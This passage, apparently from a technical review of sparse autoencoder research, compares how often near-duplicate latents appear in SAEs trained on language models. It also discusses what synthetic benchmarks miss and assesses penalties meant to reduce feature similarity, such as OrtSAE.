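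The matching pursuit SAEs produced better reconstructions but worse features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which increases the overlap between features, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, while the other designs explained less of the variance. The two researchers interpret this to mean that the more powerful encoder uses accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error without representing the features themselves. The experiment shows that making similar directions easier to encode can make the dictionary worse, but it did not count shards, so it does not show whether a better encoder would reduce them.

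Stronger correlations between features raised the explained variance of most designs and slightly lowered their F1 scores, as expected from hedging. The effect was small compared with that of feature overlap.

### What synthetic features leave out

All of these synthetic datasets represent each feature as a single fixed direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a minimum standard, since an SAE that fails when this assumption holds is unlikely to succeed on a language model, where the assumption may not hold. That argument works for failures to recover features but less well for redundancy. If some duplicates in real SAEs exist because a feature is continuous, experiments without continuous features cannot reproduce them.

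Continuous features would also undermine the scoring. If twelve latents cover the time-of-year circle, there is no list of true directions to match them with, so recovery and uniqueness are undefined. Someone could choose four points on the circle as the true directions and call eight latents redundant, or choose twelve and call none redundant.

Hierarchies raise a similar problem. The trees in SynthSAEBench give each feature at most one parent, whereas "elephant" belongs with animals, grey things and words that start with E. The benchmark also fixes which levels of the hierarchy count as features. In a language model, whether "punctuation" is a feature as well as "comma" and "period" may depend on what the researcher wants to explain. Calculating the local redundancy factor requires counting the features in each cluster, and there may be no definite number.

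The remaining settings are guesses because, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge, nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies go. Song and colleagues' experiments with clusters are further from real conditions. They pack hundreds or thousands of features into 20 dimensions, where even unrelated directions can have a cosine of 0.6 or more with their nearest neighbours. The thresholds used for real dictionaries are not very informative in so few dimensions, so these experiments can help identify possible causes of redundancy but cannot show how common it is.

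## Measurements on trained language-model dictionaries

Researchers can use synthetic data to study what causes redundancy, but they need dictionaries trained on language models to measure how common it is. Some studies find almost no duplicates, while others find a near-duplicate for most of a dictionary's ten most heavily used latents. Both results can be right because the studies use different similarity thresholds, SAE designs and ways of weighting latents.

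### Nearly identical directions are rare

Mudide and colleagues, who give the clearest count for ordinary TopK SAEs, found that almost no latents had a neighbour with cosine similarity above 0.9. They trained on about 820 million tokens of web text, using activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Their TopK SAEs had 24,576 latents, with k between 8 and 128. In Switch SAEs of the same total width, 5 to 10% of latents had such a neighbour, and the share was lower at larger k.

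Mudide and colleagues plotted the encoder directions of a Switch SAE in two dimensions and found small, isolated groups of nearly identical latents from different experts. Ordinary shards need different encoder directions to fire on different tokens, but these copies can share a direction because the router sends each token to only one expert. The copies therefore use up dictionary width but never waste an active slot.

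Switch SAEs also reconstruct slightly worse than TopK SAEs of the same width. With k = 64 and eight experts, explained variance fell from 98.9% to 98.7% on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, it fell from 96.1% to 95.5%. The drop was larger for the outputs of GPT-2's feedforward layers, from 78.2% to 73.3% at layer 8. Duplicates probably explain only part of these drops, because a Switch SAE also restricts each token's active latents to a single expert.

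The near-zero count for TopK covers only decoder cosines above 0.9, so it would miss the definite-article and possessive latents from Pythia-160M, whose decoder cosine is 0.74. Mudide and colleagues also trained their SAEs without the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents. If that loss encourages sharding, SAEs trained with it could have more near-duplicates.

Michaud and colleagues found a similar result in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, where only an atypical group of 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour above 0.97. One hundred latents would be 0.6% of a dictionary of 16,384, and a smaller share of a wider one. In one training experiment, a TopK baseline reached a maximum coherence of 0.99, which is also compatible with very few duplicates.

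The Gemma Scope distributions are good evidence that SAEs do not finely cover simple continuous features, because just 36 latents evenly spaced on a circle would have neighbours at a cosine similarity of 0.98. They are weaker evidence about the higher-dimensional features that could absorb the most latents in Michaud and colleagues' model. By a rough calculation, 10,000 latents spread evenly over a sphere in eight dimensions would have neighbours at only about 0.8. If they were scattered at random, the typical nearest neighbour would be at about 0.94. A dictionary could therefore contain thousands of latents for one such feature without any two having a cosine similarity above 0.97.

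### A survey with a lower threshold

Zhang and Wang searched for near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.7 in a much larger collection of about 610 SAEs of seven designs. The language models ranged from a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, to Gemma 2 2B. The TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries had 4,096, 16,384 or 65,536 latents. Most came from public collections, with k as high as 640. Zhang and Wang trained the rest at k = 50, 100 and 200 on 74 million tokens each, less than a tenth of what Mudide and colleagues used.

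Even at this lower threshold, few latents had a near-duplicate on average. Zhang and Wang ranked each dictionary's latents by dominance, their share of the total activation, and divided them into quarters. Across the seven designs, the average share of latents with a near-duplicate ranged from 0.2% to 3.8% in the most dominant quarter and never exceeded 2.8% in any other. These figures appear to exclude pairs split between quarters, so the full shares are probably somewhat higher.

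Some configurations had far more redundancy. In ReLU SAEs with 65,536 latents trained on the TinyStories model, 28.6% of the most dominant quarter of latents had a near-duplicate, compared with 10.3% for GPT-2 small at the same width. The TinyStories configuration had 1.34 million similar pairs, only 0.06% of all possible pairs.

The larger models in the survey had less redundancy among their dominant latents. The SAEs for the smaller models also had different training data, training lengths and activation sites, so the difference in redundancy may not be due to model size. Zhang and Wang did not measure redundancy in models larger than Gemma 2 2B.

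### Why dominant latents matter more

In symbols, the dominance of latent i on an input x, and the mean dominance by which Zhang and Wang rank latents, are

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|z_i(x)|}{\sum_j |z_j(x)|}, \qquad \bar\rho_i = \mathbb{E}_x[\rho_i(x)].$$

In the earlier example, the token's active latents, at 4.1, 2.7 and 2.6, have dominances of 0.44, 0.29 and 0.28. Across the survey, the ten latents that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation. The median was 12.0% for TopK SAEs and 15.1% for BatchTopK SAEs. Ten latents are only 0.06% of a dictionary of 16,384.

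To find out whether redundancy is concentrated among dominant latents, Zhang and Wang treated each pair with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 as a link with two endpoints. They then compared each quarter's share of the endpoints with its share of the latents that fired in their sample:

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{quarter's share of link endpoints}}{\text{quarter's share of active latents}}.$$

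An enrichment of 1 means that the quarter has the same number of links per latent as the whole dictionary. For the most dominant quarter, the median enrichment over SAEs was 1.64 (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 1.74). At that enrichment, the most dominant 25% of active latents have 41% of the link endpoints, so on average each has about twice as many links as a latent elsewhere in the dictionary.

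The enrichment figure does not measure the total number of links, so a dictionary with ten links can have the same enrichment as one with a million. The pattern did not hold in 28.5% of the SAEs, where the most dominant quarter had no excess of links.

The result fits the theory and simulations in which common features attract surplus latents, though dominance measures how much a latent is used, not how often a feature occurs. Duplication also lowers dominance, because if two copies equally split the role of a latent that would account for 10% of the activation, each accounts for only 5%. Some duplicates of important features may therefore fall into lower quarters, so the enrichment could understate how much common features attract duplicates.

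Zhang and Wang also tested whether the pattern depended on the threshold by counting similar pairs within each quarter at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. After they removed some pairs involving inactive latents, the most dominant quarter had the most pairs in 72 to 83% of SAEs at every threshold. The lowest threshold is a poor test for duplicates, however, because it is below the chance baseline of about 0.16 for 24,576 latents in 768 dimensions. A concentration of pairs above 0.1 therefore suggests that the directions of dominant latents are generally crowded, which is a weaker finding than duplication.

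### Inactive latents with similar directions

Part of the apparent redundancy came from latents that never fired in the sample. Pairs in the least dominant quarter that included such a latent made up 21.5% of all within-quarter pairs in TopK SAEs and 36.9% in BatchTopK SAEs. Zhang and Wang removed these pairs, arguing that inactive latents contribute nothing to the reconstruction and can match by accident because many of their directions have hardly moved from their random starting points.

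Chance cannot explain these pairs, even in a very wide dictionary, because a cosine of 0.7 in 768 dimensions is about 19 standard deviations above the mean for two random directions. Either training brought the directions together or they were already similar at initialization. In TopK SAEs, the auxiliary loss may be a cause, because it trains many dead latents on the same residual reconstruction error, but nobody has tested this.

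Some of the removed latents may also have been rare rather than dead. Zhang and Wang used only about 12,000 tokens for this check, so a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens had about a one in nine chance of appearing. The filter is reasonable for finding which duplicates affect most reconstructions, but it can discard duplicates of rare features, which still waste width.

### TopK and BatchTopK in the survey

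The table shows how often Zhang and Wang found near-duplicates of the most dominant latents at a threshold of 0.7, with two other designs for comparison.

| Measure | TopK | BatchTopK | ReLU | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 latents with a near-duplicate anywhere | 68.8% | 65.7% | 93.3% | 33.6% |
| Top 100 latents with a near-duplicate anywhere | 20.9% | 18.5% | 71.4% | 3.6% |
| Similar pairs within the top 10 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
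| Similar pairs within the top 100 | 17.7 | 10.7 | 296.3 | 2.3 |

In an average TopK dictionary, latents with near-duplicates were concentrated among the most dominant ones. About seven of the top ten had a near-duplicate, as did about 14 of the next 90. If the dictionary has 16,384 latents, these 21 make up only 0.13% of it, so they would barely affect an unweighted count.

It is less clear what these latents represent. The most frequent latent fired on 60% of tokens in the median TopK SAE and on 75% in the median BatchTopK SAE. Some dominant latents may therefore capture a background shared by most activations rather than a concept a person could name. Several latents with similar directions might then be dividing up that background.

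BatchTopK had fewer similar pairs than TopK among both the top 10 and the top 100. This agrees with the prediction that BatchTopK has fewer co-firing duplicates, but it is not a proper test, because the prediction is for SAEs with the same k and the median number of active latents was 49 for BatchTopK and 100 for TopK. The counts also include shards, which spare slots should not directly affect.

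ReLU SAEs had by far the most redundancy among their top 100 latents. Their L1 penalty does not discourage exact duplicates, and with a median of 354 active latents, they were under little pressure to limit how many latents they used. Averaging all seven designs would therefore overstate the redundancy of a typical TopK dictionary.

### How near-duplicates fire

Zhang and Wang found that 29.9% of pairs of latents with similar decoders fired on mostly the same tokens, while 21.5% fired on largely separate tokens. In another 15.3%, one latent's firings fell mostly inside the other's. The remaining 33.3% overlapped only in part.

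These figures look different when compared with the low-cosine control pairs. The table covers only the similar pairs that had a matching control pair, so its percentages differ slightly from these figures.

| Firing pattern | Similar decoders | Control pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Largely separate | 21.6% | 80.0% |
| Nested | 16.1% | 1.2% |
| Mostly the same tokens | 27.4% | 2.1% |
| Partial overlap | 34.9% | 16.7% |

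Latents with similar decoder directions were about 13 times as likely as the controls to be nested or to fire on mostly the same tokens, and much less likely to fire separately. Similar latents thus tend to fire together, even though examples of sharding are easier to notice.

The survey's firing data combine all seven designs, several of which had hundreds of active latents per token. The 29.9% figure may be lower for TopK SAEs with a small k, so it does not necessarily contradict the argument that TopK favours merging latents that fire together.

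Zhang and Wang used a stricter test for sharding, which required a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, an encoder cosine of at most 0.4, a gap of at least 0.45 between the two cosines, and largely separate firing. Only 2.6% of the similar pairs passed in SAEs with fewer than 50 active latents per token, and 3.8% passed in SAEs with 50 to 200. These rates are far below the 21.5% from the less strict test, which suggests that many latents that fire separately still have moderately similar encoders, although the two analyses used different sets of SAEs.

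Pairs that passed all the tests were rare, but 56.3% of the SAEs with fewer than 50 active latents had at least one. The most dominant latents may be more prone to sharding. Similar pairs within the most dominant quarter had an average encoder cosine of 0.43, compared with 0.66 in the other quarters. This is only indirect evidence, because latents with different encoders can still fire on the same tokens.

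### Agreement between separate training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether different training runs learn the same latents, whereas the findings so far concern similar latents within one dictionary. They trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They then matched latents one-to-one between runs, once by encoder cosine similarity and once by decoder cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

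Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. The cosine similarities between paired latents fell into two groups, one of close matches and one of largely unrelated pairs.

Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they included more runs, and a curve that levelled off above zero fitted the decline better than one that continued to zero. This suggests that some latents would remain unique even with many more runs, but nine runs are too few to establish the limit.

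Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M activations. Agreement between their TopK runs was about 0.80, among the highest of the designs they compared. On GPT-2, however, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents between runs than TopK SAEs did, even at comparable sparsity.

The two studies of Pythia-160M differ in several ways that could affect the result:

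| | Song and colleagues | Paulo and Belrose | Which study it should favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 16,384 | 32,768 | Song and colleagues |
| Training tokens | 500 million | 8 billion | Paulo and Belrose |
| Measure | Average decoder cosine | Share that passes both the encoder and decoder tests | Song and colleagues |
| Result | 0.80 | 42% | |

In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, agreement fell as they added latents and rose as they trained for longer. Width may therefore explain some of the difference, but training length should have had the opposite effect, since Song and colleagues trained on only a sixteenth as many tokens.

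The measures also account for some of the gap, because an average cosine of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of latents are shared, but they probably do not account for all of it. Even if all of the 42% of latents that are shared matched perfectly, the other 58% would need an average cosine of 0.66 to bring the overall average to 0.80. That is unlikely because many of them have largely unrelated partners. Song and colleagues' explanation test also points to a real difference, since 83% of its matched pairs had a decoder cosine above 0.58. If those pairs averaged 0.9 and the rest averaged 0.3, the overall average would be 0.80.

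Tuning could affect both the level of agreement and the ranking of designs. Paulo and Belrose found that raising k lowered agreement, so a TopK SAE scores better with a smaller k. The same L1 penalty can give very different numbers of active latents on different models, so a comparison that does not match those numbers could reverse the ranking. Applying both measures to the same trained SAEs would show how much of the disagreement remains without differences in tuning.

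*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that larger SAEs trained on two text-embedding models recover a growing set of stable features. This need not conflict with the falling share that Paulo and Belrose observed, because the number of stable latents can rise even as their share falls. For example, if 50% of 16,384 latents were shared, that would be 8,192 latents, whereas 42% of 32,768 is about 13,800.

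### What seed dependence implies about duplicates

A natural explanation for low agreement between the two runs is that they have spare copies of different features, as in the "Monday" and "Friday" example. Letting several latents share a partner should solve this problem, since every copy could then match the corresponding latent in the other run.

Paulo and Belrose replaced one-to-one matching with each latent's highest cosine similarity to any latent in the other dictionary, and the fraction of latents counted as shared hardly changed. Most unmatched latents therefore had no close counterpart, so surplus copies cannot be the main reason for the low agreement.

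Sharding also cannot account for most of the cases where the decoder and encoder matches disagreed. If the other run had several latents with the same decoder direction but different encoders, the decoder match might be one of them and the encoder match another. The latent would then count as unshared even though the other run had learned the same direction. But its decoder cosine would be high, and where the two matches disagreed, both cosines were usually low.

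Some of the unmatched latents responded to recognizable patterns. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run may therefore miss many features that another run would find, which is more a problem of coverage than of duplication.

A dictionary that has low agreement with one trained from a different seed can still contain duplicates. If only one run learns a feature, that run could contain two copies of it, and neither would match a feature in the other run. Seed comparisons therefore give little information about the number of duplicates, whichever study is more accurate.

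### Putting the counts on the same scale

The counts within single dictionaries are easier to compare once the threshold and the weighting are next to each other.

| SAEs | Active latents per token | Latents counted | Cosine threshold | Share with a near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, GPT-2 small, width 24,576 | 8–128 | All | 0.9 | About 0% |
| Switch, GPT-2 small, total width 24,576 | 8–128 | All | 0.9 | 5–10% |
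| Seven designs, several models, widths 4,096–131,072 | Varies | Most dominant quarter | 0.7 | 0.2–3.8% |
| TopK, several models, widths 4,096–65,536 | Median 100 | Top 100 | 0.7 | 20.9% |
| TopK, several models, widths 4,096–65,536 | Median 100 | Top 10 | 0.7 | 68.8% |

The first row supports the claim that ordinary TopK dictionaries contain almost no duplicates, and the last supports the claim that redundancy is widespread where it matters most. These results are compatible because the last row uses a looser threshold and excludes nearly the whole dictionary. No study has reported the share of a TopK dictionary's total activation that belongs to near-duplicates, which would combine both results in one measure.

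The formulas for lost capacity give a rough estimate of how much redundancy wastes. Suppose that 4% of a TopK dictionary's latents belong to similar pairs, slightly more than the highest average for any quarter in the survey. Suppose also that these latents fire five times as often as the others and that both members of a pair fire together for half of their activity. The dictionary would then lose 2% of its width and about 4% of its active slots, or two slots per token at k = 50. These assumptions are generous, and they treat every similar pair as fully redundant, which many are not.

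## Training experiments that discourage similar features

Counting near-duplicate latents does not show whether a dictionary would be better without them. Training that discourages similar latents tests this more directly. If similar latents waste capacity, the width and top-k slots freed by having fewer of them should go to features the dictionary had missed.

A similarity penalty adds a second training objective to the squared reconstruction error. The best dictionary under both objectives cannot reconstruct the training data better than the best dictionary under the error alone, so the penalty can improve reconstruction only if ordinary training gets stuck at a worse solution, for instance one with duplicate latents and no gradient to merge them. Slightly worse reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the similar latents were useful. How much reconstruction worsens and what the dictionary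 gains in return matter more.

### How OrtSAE separates latents

OrtSAE, the design by Korznikov and colleagues, is a BatchTopK SAE with one extra term in its loss. Each training step computes that term as follows:

1. Divide the latents at random into chunks of 8,192, which makes eight chunks for a dictionary of 65,536.
2. For every latent, find its highest decoder cosine with any other latent in the same chunk.
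3. Square these values and average them, first within each chunk and then over the chunks.
4. Multiply the result by 0.25 and add it to the loss.

With K chunks $C_1,\ldots,C_K$, the average in the third step is

$$L_{orth} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i\in C_k}\Big(\max_{j\in C_k,\,j\neq i}\cos(d_i,d_j)\Big)^2 .$$

Comparing every latent with every other takes about m² cosines. Comparing them only within chunks of a fixed size reduces this to 8,192 × m, which grows linearly with the width. Any two latents share a chunk in only about one step in eight, but this still amounts to about 30,000 times over the roughly 244,000 steps of training.

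Korznikov and colleagues also tried computing the penalty only every fifth step, with five times the weight, and got similar results. Training then took 11% longer than for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, or 4% longer with 64 smaller chunks. Smaller chunks separate the latents less well, and the mean nearest-neighbour cosine rose from about 0.10 with four chunks to 0.20 with 64.

The formula also determines which latents the penalty moves most. For two unit vectors with cosine c, the slope of the squared cosine as one of them rotates away from the other is

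$$2c\sqrt{1-c^2}.$$

The penalty pushes two latents apart most strongly when their cosine similarity is 0.71. The push is still 0.66 at a cosine of 0.35, but only 0.28 at 0.99, and exact copies receive none until something else separates them. The penalty therefore acts more strongly on moderately similar latents than on near-duplicates.

The penalty also gives every latent the same weight, even though latents that fire more often contribute more to reconstruction. It should therefore change rare latents more easily than common ones. But Zhang and Wang found in their survey that near-duplicates were concentrated among the most dominant latents, so average similarity over the whole dictionary could fall sharply while those duplicates remained.

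### What OrtSAE improved

In the main experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens of web text. OrtSAE's mean nearest-neighbour cosine similarity was 2.7 times lower than BatchTopK's. At an L0 of 70, OrtSAE's absorption rate was 65% lower and its composition rate 15% lower, with slightly lower explained variance and similar automated interpretability scores.

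The comparison was repeated on layer 20 of both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, again at an L0 of 70. The table includes Matryoshka SAEs, the nested design that recovered the best features in the synthetic benchmark.

| Model and measure | BatchTopK | OrtSAE | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: mean nearest-neighbour cosine | 0.354 | 0.112 | 0.148 |
| Gemma: absorption rate | 0.220 | 0.095 | 0.015 |
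| Gemma: composition rate | 0.490 | 0.340 | 0.349 |
| Gemma: explained variance | 84.3% | 83.6% | 81.1% |
| Llama: mean nearest-neighbour cosine | 0.327 | 0.107 | 0.149 |
| Llama: absorption rate | 0.148 | 0.070 | 0.022 |
| Llama: composition rate | 0.461 | 0.316 | 0.323 |
| Llama: explained variance | 76.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% |

Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a mean nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.10, so OrtSAE comes close to chance. But removing near-duplicates can explain only a small part of the drop. If 4% of the BatchTopK latents, a generous estimate given Zhang and Wang's survey, had a neighbour at 0.8 and OrtSAE lowered all of them to 0.1, the mean would fall by 0.028. It actually fell by 0.242, so most of the drop must come from latents whose neighbours were only moderately similar.

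The lower composition rate is weak evidence of better features. The rate is the share of variance in the decoder directions that a meta-SAE can reconstruct from 16,384 meta-latents, with an average of four active for each direction. The meta-SAE finds components that many directions share, and the penalty removes shared components whether or not they come from composite features. OrtSAE also scores well on the paper's measure of how often three latents are all similar to one another, but that measure also depends on the decoder geometry that the penalty changes directly.

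Absorption is a more independent test because it measures whether latents fire where they should. Penalising similarity between the "elephant" and "starts with E" latents encourages the SAE to remove their shared component from the "elephant" latent. The "starts with E" latent must then also fire on "elephant", or the reconstruction will lack that component.

The size of the improvement on layer 12 is a little uncertain. A fall of 0.17, or 65%, implies a rate of about 0.09 for OrtSAE, but an appendix on chunk sizes gives 0.15 to 0.20 at the same L0. The layer-20 results imply reductions of 57% for Gemma and 53% for Llama, so a reduction of about half is well supported.

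Some individual latents show the same change. Korznikov and colleagues approximated BatchTopK latents as sums of a few OrtSAE latents and kept only sums with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the original latent. One BatchTopK latent that fired only on "Queen" matched the sum of an OrtSAE latent for the same word and another for royal titles. A BatchTopK latent for "jaw" matched the sum of three OrtSAE latents, one for the word itself, one for mouths, and one for the letters "aw". These are selected examples, so they don't show how many latents decompose this clearly.

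OrtSAE also did slightly better at spurious correlation removal. In this test, researchers delete latents to stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant property, such as gender when it predicts a profession. The score rose from 0.308 to 0.322 on Gemma's layer 20 and from 0.103 to 0.151 on Llama. Matryoshka SAEs scored higher, at 0.385 on Gemma and 0.191 on Llama. Sparse probing showed no clear difference between the designs.

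### Whether the dictionary gained new features

Korznikov and colleagues write that OrtSAE "discovers 9% more distinct features". The 9% is the share of OrtSAE's latents that had no close match in a BatchTopK SAE, not an increase in the number of concepts covered. Both SAEs had an L0 of 70, and a latent counted as unique if its cosine similarity with every latent in the other dictionary was below 0.2. By this definition, about 5,900 of OrtSAE's latents (9%) were unique, compared with about 980 of BatchTopK's (1.5%).

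A latent can pass this test without representing anything in the language model. A random direction would usually have a similarity of about 0.1 to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so a dead latent that had barely moved from its initial direction would count as unique. The paper doesn't mention filtering out dead latents for this comparison, and it doesn't score the interpretability of the unique latents separately, which would help show whether they are new features.

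Paulo and Belrose found that different starting weights also produce latents with no close counterpart. Comparing two BatchTopK runs would show how many unique latents to expect without a penalty. But seed differences alone should affect both dictionaries about equally, so they don't easily explain why one has six times as many unique latents as the other. OrtSAE seems to learn directions that BatchTopK misses, but the test doesn't establish that these directions are features.

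### The price in active latents

Explained variance fell by 0.7 percentage points on both models in the table. For layer 12, Korznikov and colleagues also measured the language model's prediction loss after replacing its activations with the SAE's reconstructions. The original model's loss is 2.4533, and lower is better.

| L0 | Loss with BatchTopK | Added by OrtSAE | Added by Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
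| 40 | 2.5623 | 0.0023 | 0.0163 |
| 70 | 2.5312 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 2.5152 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 |
| 130 | 2.5020 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

Raising BatchTopK's L0 from 40 to 70 lowers the loss by 0.0311, or about 0.001 for each extra active slot. OrtSAE's disadvantage is therefore about the same as removing two active slots from BatchTopK at an L0 of 40, or one at 70. Differences this small could also arise by chance between training runs.

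Discouraging similar features does the most harm when there are few slots, as one would expect if some similar latents save slots. Splitting a combined latent such as "elephant" takes an extra slot, which hardly matters with 130 slots but displaces a more useful latent with 40.

There is no sign that the penalty recovered much wasted capacity. The earlier rough estimate was that near-duplicates could waste about 4% of a TopK dictionary's active slots, or nearly three slots per token at an L0 of 70. Recovering them would lower the loss by about 0.002, but the loss rose slightly. The penalty may have recovered some wasted slots while using up others by breaking apart useful combinations, or there may have been little waste to recover. The overall change in loss is consistent with either explanation.

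Matryoshka SAEs reduce similarity without penalising it. Their first latents have to reconstruct the activation alone, so a general latent among them cannot leave exceptions for a later, more specific latent to cover. The specific latent then only has to add what is missing. On Gemma's layer 20, neighbouring latents were more similar in Matryoshka SAEs than in OrtSAE, but absorption was only a sixth as high. Lower cosine similarity therefore does not guarantee less absorption or a better dictionary.

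The Matryoshka design reduces reconstruction quality more, with explained variance 3.2 points below BatchTopK's on Gemma and 4.7 points below on Llama. Its small early dictionaries are also prone to hedging.

### Penalising every pair of latents

OrtSAE penalises each latent's nearest neighbour. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*, penalise all pairs of latents in a TopK SAE. If D is the decoder matrix, then $D^{\top}D$ contains the inner product of every two decoder directions, and the entries below its diagonal include each pair once. The training objective is

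$$\ell(x) = \frac{\lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2} + \lambda\sum_{i<j}\langle d_i,d_j\rangle^2 .$$

They started from an SAE with 65,536 latents already trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, set k to 20, and continued training on mathematical problems. To save computation, they applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen latents at each step. They compared λ = 0, $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, and the penalty term fell steadily as λ increased.

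Like the mean cosine over all pairs, the penalty mainly reflects slight similarities throughout the dictionary, so that decline does not show how many duplicates were removed. Among 1,024 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the sum of squared cosines would be about 227, and one pair of exact copies would add only 1. The penalty also uses inner products instead of cosines, so it measures angles only if the decoder directions have a fixed length. Otherwise an SAE could lower the penalty by shortening the directions and increasing the latent values to compensate.

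At the minimum of the training objective, the penalty increases reconstruction error by at most λ times the fall in the penalty term. Otherwise, the dictionary trained without the penalty would have a lower total loss. If the penalty term falls by 100, for example, the limit is 0.01% of the activation's squared length at λ = $10^{-6}$, 0.1% at $10^{-5}$ and 1% at $10^{-4}$. Training may not reach the minimum, so these figures indicate only the scale.

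To test whether discouraging similar features hurts performance, Miller and colleagues measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found no significant difference between the four settings. This test is more lenient than reconstruction error because they first froze the decoder and fine-tuned the language model with the SAE in place, which let the model adapt to the dictionary. The result shows that a language model can learn to work with a dictionary whose features are more nearly perpendicular, but not that such a dictionary describes the original model equally well.

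They also argue that near-perpendicular directions make the sparse code unique, citing a theorem that guarantees uniqueness when

$$k < \frac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big),$$

where μ is the maximum coherence. For k = 20, every pair must have an absolute cosine below 0.026. The lowest maximum that geometry could allow for 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions is about 0.020, and random directions would reach about 0.14, which guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 4. A fall in the average similarity is therefore far from enough to establish the guarantee. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so the codes could still be unique without it, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate that they are.

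Interpretability scores did not change significantly. Given an explanation of a latent, a language model picked the matching text from five options about 40% of the time at every penalty strength, compared with 20% for guessing. Miller and colleagues also converted 1,000 explanations for each SAE into vectors and found that the average cosine similarity between them fell as the penalty increased. Since this average covers all pairs, the drop suggests more varied explanations across the dictionary, but it is weak evidence about whether particular duplicates disappeared.

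With λ = $10^{-4}$, the SAE used only about two-thirds as many latents as it did without the penalty. If the penalty had freed duplicates to represent missing features, those latents should have stayed in use. Miller and colleagues suggest that a more nearly perpendicular dictionary needs fewer overlapping latents, but they acknowledge that a failure of training could partly explain the unused ones. The mathematical text may also contain too few concepts to occupy 65,536 latents.

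### Removing the copies that routing creates

Duplicate features are more clearly wasteful when the SAE's architecture forces them, as a Switch SAE does by routing each activation to a single expert. In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) instead route each activation to several experts. One expert can then supply a grammatical feature such as "plural noun" while others supply the topic, so the topic experts don't need their own copies of the grammatical feature.

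The Scale SAE has 24,576 latents and was trained on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. A router assigns each expert a probability and selects the few experts with the highest probabilities. A single TopK step then chooses among the latents of all the selected experts. The reconstruction is the sum of the experts' outputs, weighted by their probabilities.

The second change, feature scaling, exaggerates the differences between encoder directions within an expert. If $\bar{w}$ is the expert's average encoder direction, each latent uses

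$$\hat{w}_j = \bar{w} + (1+\omega)(w_j-\bar{w}),$$

where ω is a learned number that became positive in training. For example, suppose the average and the individual deviations are all perpendicular and of length 1. Two encoder directions then have a cosine of 0.5 without scaling and 0.2 with ω = 1.

However, feature scaling does not enlarge the set of possible encoders, since ordinary training could produce the same ones by increasing the same deviations. Its benefit must therefore come from making some solutions easier to reach in training. This supports the earlier suggestion that some redundancy persists because training fails to remove it.

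Xu and colleagues measured the share of latents whose cosine similarity to another latent exceeded 0.9. The share was high with one active expert and much lower with two or more. Feature scaling lowered it further in most settings, by more than half at an L0 of 16. They report 99% less redundancy and 24% lower reconstruction error than existing multi-expert SAEs. If the reduction in redundancy started from the 5 to 10% that Mudide and colleagues found in Switch SAEs, it would leave only 12 to 25 redundant latents in the dictionary, close to the level of an ordinary TopK SAE.

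Lower redundancy and better reconstruction occurred together in Scale SAEs, unlike in OrtSAE. The main comparison gives each token 768 latents to choose from in every case, so the improvement does not come from having more candidates. A Switch SAE has 32 experts of 768 latents and activates one. A Scale SAE might have 64 experts of 384 latents and activate two, or 256 experts of 96 and activate eight. However, a Switch SAE has only 32 possible sets of candidates, while choosing two experts from 64 gives 2,016. The better reconstruction could come from this flexibility as well as from having fewer duplicates. The two effects are hard to separate because the flexibility makes the duplicates unnecessary.

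The comparison with ordinary TopK is less informative. Xu and colleagues matched the SAEs on computation, which left their TopK baseline with only 768 latents, no more than the number of dimensions in the activation. At an L0 of 64, the Scale SAE's error was 42% lower than the best baseline's, but this does not show that it would outperform a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents.

They also measured how many active latents each pair of verbs shared. Feature scaling reduced this overlap by an average of 6% when several experts were active, which they interpret as greater diversity. Overlap was already low when only one expert was active, but they attribute this to redundancy, with similar words activating different copies of the same feature. Low overlap can therefore reflect either diversity or duplication, and distinguishing them requires comparing the latents' directions.

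Some duplication within experts remained. On the word "apples" in a sentence about fruit, two latents from the same expert were both active, and Xu and colleagues interpreted both as about Apple and its iOS software. If the two latents have the same meaning, one of them wastes a slot on that token. But each label is based only on the five tokens on which the latent fired most strongly, so the two may differ on other tokens.

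### Stabilising similar latents instead of separating them

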